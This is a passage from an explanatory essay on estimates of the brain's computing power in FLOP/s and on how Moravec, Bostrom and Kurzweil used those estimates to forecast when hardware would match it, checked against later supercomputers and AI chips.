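| Hodgkin and Huxley's model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell wall, every 0.1 milliseconds | 1,000,000 | 10^17 |

He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary.

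The third estimate is for learning, because synapses change strength with experience. Carlsmith allows from less than one FLOP to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. The low figure is possible because many of these changes are slow, so a program could update them less often than it handles spikes. Adding the three estimates would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he keeps the range at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs don't justify that much precision.

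The brain also sends signals in other ways. Some chemicals spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, respond to activity at synapses, and some neurons have direct electrical connections. Carlsmith doesn't deny that these matter, but argues that most are slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than ordinary spikes, so a computer could include them without needing much more computing power. He admits that his argument relies partly on what neuroscientists have chosen to study, which may reflect the limits of their instruments. Textbook figures have been wrong by large factors before. For example, neuroscientists long believed that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one, until better counts showed roughly equal numbers.

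### A deep network for a single neuron

Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the biggest source of uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to work out when neurons fire. Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Inputs that arrive on the same branch can strengthen or weaken each other, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as only delivering inputs to the cell body.

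Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the study and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, argued that computation in the dendrites adds little. A simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 additions and then one calculation to decide the output. If that calculation takes 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010. If the inputs instead go to 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and does its own 10-FLOP calculation before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree adds only about eleven times the original number of FLOPs.

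The argument works if a program would do all 1,000 additions at every time step anyway. It is much weaker if the program skips idle synapses, as Carlsmith's budget assumes. At one spike per second per input, only about one of the 1,000 inputs is active in any given millisecond, so the program needs about 1 FLOP per millisecond. If 100 branches each need a 10-FLOP calculation every millisecond, that rises to about 1,000.

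Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the complexity of a neuron directly. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron would respond to random inputs at 1,278 synapses. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly and captured 94.6% of the variation in its voltage. When the researchers removed one type of ion channel, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the interactions these receptors create seem to account for most of the difficulty.

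Carlsmith calculated the cost of this network, and Beniaguev told him that the result looked about right:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations.
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million.
- Total: about 10 million per millisecond of simulated time, or 10^10 per second. Each is two FLOPs, which gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
- Whole brain: 2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

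This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Skipping idle inputs would nearly eliminate the first layer's computation, since almost all of its inputs are zero at any moment, but the other six layers alone would still need about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is far above that range.

There are better reasons to doubt the figure. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper limit and expect a smaller one could do the same job. Their network imitated a simulated neuron, and nobody has shown that the simulation behaves like a real neuron when it receives the inputs it would get in a living brain. They also tried to predict every spike and the exact voltage, but the rest of the brain may respond only to how often a neuron fires.

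Carlsmith adds that predicting something can take far more computation than the thing itself performs, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed avoiding this objection by trying to teach a single living neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's study, was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

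### How much detail a computer has to reproduce

The largest disagreements about the brain's computing power are really about detail. A simulation can represent groups of neurons, single neurons, the chemistry inside them or individual molecules, and each step down multiplies the cost. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirement at many levels. Carlsmith cites these:

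| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| The chemical reactions inside cells | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the estimate for spiking neurons, 10^18 FLOP/s, doesn't fit the roadmap's own method, which multiplies 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps per second and should give 10^19. But a tenfold error hardly matters when the estimates span a factor of 10^28. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They had chosen to attend the workshop, so they were hardly a neutral sample.

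Bostrom made a similar calculation from the Blue Brain project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons from the cortex on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. He concluded that simulating the whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is right for about 10^10 neurons, roughly the number in the cortex, but the 10^11 neurons he assumed for the whole brain would need 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

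Carlsmith expects less detail to be enough because one cell can influence another only through the signals it sends. A model that receives the same inputs as a neuron and sends the same outputs can therefore replace it, whatever chemistry the model leaves out. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much chemistry a model needs to get the outputs right, and nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs to check.

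Two examples suggest that simple models can be enough to reproduce what neurons do. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons produce the rhythm that drives the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that versions with very different properties produced nearly the same rhythm, so matching the function doesn't require matching every synapse. In locusts, one neuron helps the animal jump away from approaching objects. Its complicated electrical behaviour seems to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a computer could do directly.

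Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the stomach circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it move smoothly between slower and faster rhythms, which most models don't reproduce. There may also be a selection effect, since circuits that simple models fail to capture don't become success stories.

Counting parts can be a misleading way to estimate computing power. A digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers. Someone who didn't know what the circuit was for and counted each transistor as one operation would overestimate its computing power by a factor of thousands. An estimate based on synapses could have the same flaw if many synapses work together on one simple step.

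Knowing every part of the brain might not tell us which parts we can leave out when estimating its computing power. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor from an early personal computer. They could observe and alter any part of it, but these methods didn't reveal how it processed information.

Bostrom thought that programs could probably do the work of groups of 1,000 neurons with much less computation than simulating each neuron would take, as Moravec's estimate requires. But he also thought researchers might need a working model of the whole brain before they could find those shortcuts. If so, the first machine to copy the brain would need much more computing power than later ones.

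### Brain emulations and the largest simulations

A project that aims to copy the brain needs more detail than one that aims only to match its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of their wiring, the variety of their cell types and the length of their time steps. A model at the demanding end of these scales has a complete and verified map of connections, neurons divided into separate compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of a microsecond or less. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

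Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the hardware needed to simulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, in models that range from treating a neuron as a single point to dividing it into five compartments. The whole brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, an advanced AI chip, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need at least four. The researchers conclude that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does.

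If a human neuron needs as much computation and memory to simulate as a mouse neuron, simulating 10^11 human neurons would need 3 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.5 to 3 petabytes of memory. These figures may be too low, because human neurons may have more synapses than mouse neurons. A model at the demanding end of the seven scales would need far more, because it would use much shorter time steps and include processes that these neuron models omit.

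Existing simulations trade size against realism:

- **Nearly human in scale, with simple neurons.** Researchers have run simulations that approach the size of the human brain on large clusters of graphics processors. They tested what the hardware could do, and their neurons and connections are much simpler than real ones.
- **Detailed, but small.** In 2024 the Blue Brain project released a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It ran on the project's own supercomputer. Its neurons have many compartments and realistic channels, but its wiring is a statistical guess. The programmers placed the neurons in a virtual volume, connected those whose branches came close together, and then removed connections until the density matched measurements.
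- **Real wiring, in an insect.** The fruit fly has a complete wiring map of its brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Models that use the map have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. A single graphics processor can run a nervous system of this size.

The rat model has about 1/24,000 as many neurons as a human brain. Its electrical activity resembles that of living tissue, on a scale of milliseconds in some tests. But in the stomach circuit, different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't prove the model has the right mechanisms.

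For brains as large as a mouse's, missing data is a more basic problem than missing hardware. The most thoroughly mapped piece of human brain is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Checking the wiring of a mouse brain could cost more than a billion dollars at recent prices, although automated methods are cutting that quickly. No technique can record the activity of all the neurons in a mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect one soon. They recommend studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then using the results to fill in what nobody can measure in larger brains.

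### The energy limit

Physics offers a way to limit the brain's computing power without deciding which details matter. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing information has a minimum energy cost. According to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the calculation is:

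- Minimum energy per bit: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules.
- Maximum erasures: 20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 = 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer running on the brain's energy can do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Stricter assumptions about each FLOP give lower limits, which Carlsmith also calculated:

| Assumption | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
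|---|---|
| Each FLOP erases one bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Each 8-bit FLOP turns two numbers into one and so erases 8 bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| Each FLOP uses at least one molecule of ATP | About 10^20 |
| Each FLOP is an 8-bit multiplication in a current type of digital circuit, which erases about 500 bits | 10^19 |

The estimate of 2 × 10^21 from Beniaguev's network exceeds all but the first of these limits. Even an ideal conventional computer, which erases its inputs, could not run that network for every neuron at 8-bit precision with the energy the brain uses. Either the network does far more arithmetic than the task needs, or neurons work in a way that is very inefficient to imitate with conventional arithmetic.

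Because of the second possibility, 7 × 10^21 is not a strict ceiling. Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but an operation that erases one bit might take a computer many FLOPs to reproduce.

Some computations don't have to erase any information. A multiplication that keeps one of its inputs along with the result is reversible, because the other input can be recovered. In principle, a computer can do almost any calculation this way with a modest increase in time and memory. If the brain did so, we could infer little from its energy use about the FLOP/s needed to match it.

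To get an upper bound from the limit, Carlsmith must also assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to replace it. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, whom he consulted, seemed to expect both to be true. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible.

Carlsmith's strongest evidence is how much energy the brain wastes. A single spike in the cortex releases 10 to 100 billion times *kT*, where one *kT* is slightly more than the minimum for erasing a bit. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 *kT*. Reversible computing would require components that lose almost no energy, but brain cells are large, warm and noisy. Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do the useful work of one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2 × 10^19.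 Carlsmith finds these arguments convincing but notes that they depend on how the brain uses energy and hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

### What "the brain's FLOP/s" can mean

The bridge comparison that Carlsmith uses to define his question also explains the weakness of the energy limit. FLOPs are the bricks and energy is the mortar. Suppose every brick in a new bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to match it. If it is steel, you can infer very little from the mortar, because steel may need much less of it to do the same work. Nobody knows whether the brain works through operations like FLOPs, so we may be able to infer little from its energy use about how many FLOPs would match it.

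For the same reason, there is no single number of FLOP/s that is "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith separates four things that people might mean by the phrase:

1. The FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. This is the closest to his own question, but the brain is only one example of a system that performs them, so studying it can show that a budget is large enough and can't show how small the budget could be.
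2. The FLOP/s needed to perform the tasks in a way that resembles the brain. The answer depends on how close the resemblance has to be, which is why the roadmap's figures cover such a wide range.
3. The FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually find, by training or by engineering. This matters most for forecasting, and it depends on how good the search is as well as on the brain.
4. The FLOP/s of the brain considered as if it were a computer. Carlsmith argues that this either reduces to one of the first two meanings or raises new problems.

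The published estimates address different questions on this list. Moravec's own descriptions suggest that he meant the first. Kurzweil's 10^19 and the requirements for emulation concern the second. A gap between 10^14 and 10^19 may therefore reflect different questions rather than disagreement about the brain.

Carlsmith's overall conclusion concerns the first meaning. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given suitable software, and he puts the chance that they need more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. These probabilities are his own judgment after consulting more than 30 experts. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures more than the field does.

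Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, finds the arguments for budgets below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 more convincing than those for budgets above it, because much of the brain's activity is noisy and redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch as an engineer could. But he concedes that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary, so the method favours low answers.

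### Estimates since 2020

Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain is the most useful of the newer ones. Scaled up to a human brain, it gives a range that overlaps the top of Carlsmith's and extends slightly beyond it. They estimate the computation needed to simulate a whole neuron, while he estimates it separately for spikes, firing decisions and learning, so the two calculations are partly independent. But both assume that models of whole neurons capture what matters, so both would be too low if chemistry inside the cell turned out to be essential.

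*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adds no evidence, because its 10^16 FLOP/s is only a reference unit.

Recordings from living animals provide a more independent check. Cowley and colleagues fitted compact models to neurons in the monkey visual cortex, which weakens the general case for expecting any accurate model of a neuron to be huge. Their models don't refute Beniaguev's result, because they predict how strongly a neuron responds to a picture, whereas his network predicts each spike from the inputs at every synapse. His team released its data so that others could look for a smaller network that does the same job. Finding one would directly lower the estimate of 2 × 10^21.

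## How the arrival dates were calculated

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster needs two more numbers: how fast computers are now, and how long their speed takes to double. The calculation is then a single line:

*years to wait = doubling time × log2(target speed ÷ present speed)*

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target speed to the present speed. Moravec and Bostrom assumed a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil argued that the doubling time itself shrinks, which requires a longer formula.

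### Working the formula

In 1998, according to Moravec, an AI or robotics program typically ran on about 500 MIPS. His target of 100 million MIPS was 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings away. He gave a doubling time of two years for the decades after the war, 18 months for the 1980s, and 12 months for the late 1990s. The table applies each doubling time to his target and to three other values from Carlsmith's range.

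| Target (operations per second) | Doublings from 500 MIPS | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 14.3 | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10^15 | 20.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | 27.6 | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the arrival date by only 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years. An error in the doubling time affects the whole wait. Going from 12 months to 24 delays Moravec's date by almost 18 years. At the 12-month pace, his brain estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 200,000 to cause the same delay. The two errors also compound, because each extra doubling takes longer when progress is slow. Carlsmith's full range of brain estimates, from 10^13 to 10^17, covers 13 years of progress at the fastest rate and 27 at the slowest.

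Moravec's forecast of the 2020s was later than the trend he described would suggest. The formula gives 2016 for a doubling time of 12 months, which he called the present rate. His date fits a doubling time of about 18 months.

The dates also depend on the starting speed. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book, Moravec (1998) puts personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. With that starting speed, the three dates for his target become 2017, 2027 and 2037.

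### Moravec's successive dates

Moravec's first forecast, in a 1976 essay, was for the mid-1980s. He estimated that 1,000 dollars would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that a million of these would match a brain. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousandth of the computing power needed. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, so a thousandfold drop would normally take 15 years. He expected it in ten because prices had sometimes fallen a hundredfold in five years when a new mass market opened, as with transistor radios and pocket calculators. He thought microprocessors were about to cause a similar drop.

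In 2004, Moravec described that early plan as a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars. That fits the essay's prices, at which a million small computers would have cost a billion dollars in 1976. By the end of the 1970s he realised that nobody would fund such a project. He then thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he stopped assuming a special effort and projected the historical fall in computing costs forward. He recalled that this gave 10^13 operations per second in a 10,000-dollar computer by about 2020 or 2030.

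The formula reproduces his next forecast. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or doubled every two years. Desktop and robot computers then did about a million operations per second. Reaching 10^13 would take 23 doublings, or 46 years, and he predicted that hardware would match the brain "in less than fifty years".

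By 1998 he had raised the target to 10^14, which at a two-year doubling time would have added almost seven years. He still moved the date earlier, to before 2030, because new data had convinced him that computing costs were falling faster than before.

He also had to argue that the pace would last. His main evidence was that engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, many wrote that the end was near, fearing that chips would overheat, stray radiation would erase memory cells, and tiny transistors would vary too much to be usable. The industry solved these problems with methods that already existed in research laboratories, and progress sped up. He expected it to solve the problems people worried about in 1996 too, which were billion-dollar factories and electrons leaking out of transistors a tenth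 of a micrometre across.

For the next ten years he relied on prototypes already working in company laboratories, which pointed to chips of more than 100,000 MIPS. After that he counted on switches that use the wave behaviour of electrons, which researchers had mostly demonstrated near absolute zero. The second half of the forecast was therefore much more speculative than the first, but it also left more room for delay. From 100,000 MIPS in 2008, computing power had to double only ten more times, and a doubling every 26 months would have been enough to reach the target by 2030.

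### Why a 1,000-dollar machine

Moravec chose 1,000 dollars because at roughly that price a machine's "brain" would cost less than a person. The choice of price affects the date as much as the estimate of the brain does. A 20-million-dollar supercomputer, the kind he ruled out for AI, costs 20,000 times as much as a 1,000-dollar computer. If both deliver the same speed per dollar, the cheaper one reaches any given speed 14 doublings later, which is 14 years at the 12-month pace and 21 at the 18-month pace. That delay is slightly more than the effect of Carlsmith's whole range of brain estimates.

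David Villa, who commented on Moravec's paper, asked why someone shouldn't spend the 20 million dollars right away. He argued that this would prove human-level machine intelligence is possible, and that a little more money might produce a machine beyond the human level that could then improve itself. Moravec replied that a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that hardly anyone outside the field saw enough promise in AI to pay for it. He also thought money was a poor substitute for time, because it buys "merely linear increases" in computing power while waiting brings exponential ones.

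He had worked this out in a small model for another commentator, Robin Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley. In the model, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs 100,000 dollars a year to run, and the cost of computing halves every year. Each computer reaches 10^8 MIPS in year 20. If the employer dismisses all but ten researchers and gives each of the ten a computer costing 10 million dollars a year, the same speed arrives in year 14, so spending a hundred times as much on each machine saves only six years.

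Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries in that time, since many advances depend on luck and so take many attempts. Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many attempts were needed. He added that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. The model can be used to calculate when a given speed becomes affordable, but Moravec left out the amount of research needed.

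### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom calculated dates for the fastest computer in the world, whatever it cost. In December 1997 that machine ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He used doubling times of 12 and 18 months:

- For 10^14, his lower estimate of the brain, the machine needed 6.1 doublings. The formula gives the end of 2003 or early 2007. Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008.
- For 10^17, his upper estimate, it needed 16 doublings. The formula gives the end of 2013 or the end of 2021. Bostrom gave 2015 to 2024.

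His published dates are up to two years later than the ones the formula gives, which makes little difference in a range this wide. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines, depending on their funding.

Bostrom also explained why the doubling time is hard to choose. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. People who cite "Moore's law" may mean either rate, or whatever rate the latest data show, and they may apply it to component density, processor speed or computing power per dollar. Bostrom preferred the last, adjusted for inflation, because engineers could make computing cheaper without making transistors smaller.

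He did not trust any version of Moore's law for more than about fifteen years. After 2012, he wrote, computing power might well continue to double every 12 or 18 months, but nobody could use the law to argue that it would. A forecaster would have to study what was physically possible, which can show only what engineers could build if people wanted it, not when they would build it. By this standard, his range of dates for 10^14 is a reasonable extrapolation, but his range for 10^17 is not, because all of it falls after 2012. He published it anyway, noting that promising technologies were under development and that he saw no direct reason for the trend to stop.

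*Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec* (Modha, 2007) quotes the IBM executive Alfred Zollar as saying that by 2010 supercomputers would perform 10^15 calculations per second and match the speed of the human brain. The hardware part of that forecast was quite safe, because IBM's Blue Gene/L was already less than two doublings short of that rate in 2005.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. His points curved upwards on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. He reported in his 2001 essay that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

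Kurzweil explained the curve with a model of how advances in technology lead to further advances. The model, in the appendix to his 2005 book, uses three variables: *V*, the computing power that a unit of money buys; *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and *t*, time. The letters *c1* to *c4* are constants.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V = c1 W*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: *dW/dt = c2 V*.
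3. Together these give *dW/dt = c1 c2 W*. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth: *W = W0 e^(c1 c2 t)*. The doubling time stays constant.
4. The resources that society spends on computing, *N*, also grow exponentially: *N = c3 e^(c4 t)*. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and computing power: *dW/dt = c2 N V = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W*.
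5. Dividing by *W* and integrating gives *ln W = (c1 c2 c3 / c4) e^(c4 t) + constant*. The logarithm of knowledge itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

He then fitted a curve of this shape to his data. If *S* is the number of calculations per second for 1,000 dollars, the curve is:

*log10 S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11*

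With these constants, *S* is 10^-5 in 1900, or about one calculation a day, and 10^9.4 in 2000. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for the brain. For 2026, the same steps give an exponent of 17.04, or about 10^17 calculations per second.

| Year | Calculations per second for 1,000 dollars | Doubling time at that point on the curve |
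|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^-5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

The curve is so steep by the 2020s that halving the brain estimate, as Kurzweil did between 2001 and 2005, moves the date by less than a year, so he could keep 2023 as the date. The last row is his date for a $1,000 computer that equals ten billion human brains.

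The acceleration affects the second of these dates much more than the first. If the doubling time had stayed at its value for 2000, computers would have reached 10^16 per 1,000 dollars in 2026 instead of 2023, and 10^26 in about 2066 instead of 2049.

Kurzweil's predictions did not always match his own curve. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument with page references, he expected 1,000 dollars to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The curve in the appendix reaches that level in 2026 and about 10^19 by 2032. In *The Singularity*, a talk from around the time of his essay, Kurzweil said a 1,000-dollar computer with the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second was about twenty years away.

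The figures for 2000 onwards in Kurzweil's 2001 essay also assume that the computer performs only the simple operations of a neural network, which he thought special circuits could do at least a hundred times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this saving brought the date forward by about six years. Without it, a 1,000-dollar computer would match his figure for the brain's computing power in about 2029.

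### What the curve assumes

The equations assume that knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. Kurzweil considered this cautious because the effects of separate innovations multiply rather than add. He also examined stronger feedback, in which the growth rate of knowledge (*dW/dt*) is proportional to knowledge (*W*) raised to a power greater than 1. Knowledge then becomes infinite at a definite date. He rejected this result because matter and energy appear to be finite.

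He did not discuss powers below 1, for which each new improvement is harder to find than the last. With a power of one half and constant resources, knowledge grows only as the square of time, and the doubling time gets longer every year. Exponential growth on constant resources requires a power of exactly 1. Bostrom's paper contains some evidence that improvements were getting harder. A new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost more than 2 billion dollars, and the industry spent 20 to 30 billion a year on research. These figures had been rising for years, and Bostrom warned that progress could slow if spending levelled off.

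The equations also fit the curve badly. The two agree only if *c4*, the growth rate of resources, is ln(3.4)/100, or 1.2% a year. But according to AI Impacts, Kurzweil expected annual spending on computing to rise from 100 billion dollars to a trillion by 2030, which is nearly 10% a year. At that rate, the doubling time in his model would shrink several times faster than it did in his data. The model explains why a curve might bend upwards, but it does not predict this one. The 2023 date comes from fitting a line to twentieth-century machines and extending it 23 years, so it has the weakness that Bostrom described.

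Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, but he argued that the trend in computing power was older than the chip and would continue. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits, with each technology taking over as the previous one reached its limits. He thought the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits. Four successful transitions are some reason to expect a fifth, but they don't show that it will come on time. A pause of several years between technologies would delay the arrival date by just as long.

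### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the dates for hardware only. Where Moravec reported a forecast years later, the year is the one he gave for it.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Type of machine | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1976 | 10^12 | A million dollars' worth of linked small computers | About 1986 |
| Moravec | Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
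| Moravec | Mid-1980s | 10^13 | 10,000-dollar computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec | 1991 | 10^13 | Price not stated | Before 2041 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 | Largest supercomputers | By about 2008 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 | 1,000-dollar computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Supercomputer | By 2010 |
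| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 1,000-dollar computer | Around 2020 or 2023 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^16 | 1,000-dollar computer | Around 2023 |
| Zollar, quoted by Modha | 2007 | 10^15 | Supercomputer | By 2010 |

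## What computers have reached since the forecasts

The forecasters did better on supercomputers than on cheap computers. The fastest machines passed every speed the forecasters named, mostly within the dates they gave. In late 2026, 1,000 dollars buys between one-sixth and five times Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, depending on precision. Even the highest of these speeds is about a two-hundredth of what Kurzweil's curve gives for that year.

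### The fastest supercomputers

TOP500 has ranked supercomputers on the same 64-bit test since 1993, which makes these forecasts easy to check. IBM's Blue Gene/L became the first machine above Moravec's figure in June 2005, when it reached 1.37 × 10^14 FLOP/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2005). IBM's Roadrunner was the first to pass 10^15 FLOP/s (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*). Summit reached 1.22 × 10^17 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2018), and TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) describes Frontier as the first true exascale machine.

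| Speed passed (FLOP/s) | First machine | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | Bostrom: 2004–2008; Moravec: by about 2008 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | Zollar of IBM: by 2010 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | Kurzweil: by 2010 |
| 10^17 | Summit | June 2018 | Bostrom: 2015–2024 |
| 10^18 | Frontier | June 2022 | None |

Only Kurzweil's date was missed, by three years. Bostrom's second date was right, even though it fell beyond the fifteen years for which he trusted Moore's law. The record speed took 20.5 years to rise from his starting point of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second in December 1997 to Summit's speed. It doubled every 15 months on average, halfway between the 12 and 18 months he assumed.

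Moravec had written that the biggest supercomputers of 2008 would be "more than powerful enough" to match a brain, and Roadrunner had ten times the speed he thought necessary. It cost about 100 million dollars and had 98 terabytes of memory, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy’s ‘Roadrunner’ breaks petaflop* (2008). That much memory is almost exactly the 100 million megabytes he attributed to the brain's synapses. His forecast for single chips was also close. He expected more than 100,000 MIPS per chip by about 2008, and Roadrunner's 12,240 main processors, relatives of the one in the PlayStation 3, averaged about 84,000 each on the test.

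The record has grown more slowly since then. LineShine's 2.2 × 10^18 is twice Frontier's first score, so the latest doubling took four years. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the ten leading systems did not change between June and November 2026, and only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest ever.

The reason is that manufacturers now sell their best chips to AI companies, whose machines mostly stay off the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it doubles every nine months, faster than the 1990s forecasts assumed. The two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, together have the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about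 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the two sites can do about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, over 250 times LineShine's score on the mixed-precision test.

Moravec did not foresee this spending. He ruled out even a $20 million computer for AI and expected scientific work to have priority on the largest computers, but AI now gets more computing power than that work does.

### What 1,000 dollars buys

Moravec's prediction that 100 million MIPS would arrive in home computers before 2030 has come true if a graphics card's arithmetic counts as MIPS. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the most powerful card sold to consumers, has 21,760 cores. Each can do two 32-bit operations per clock cycle, at a standard top speed of about 2.41 billion cycles per second:

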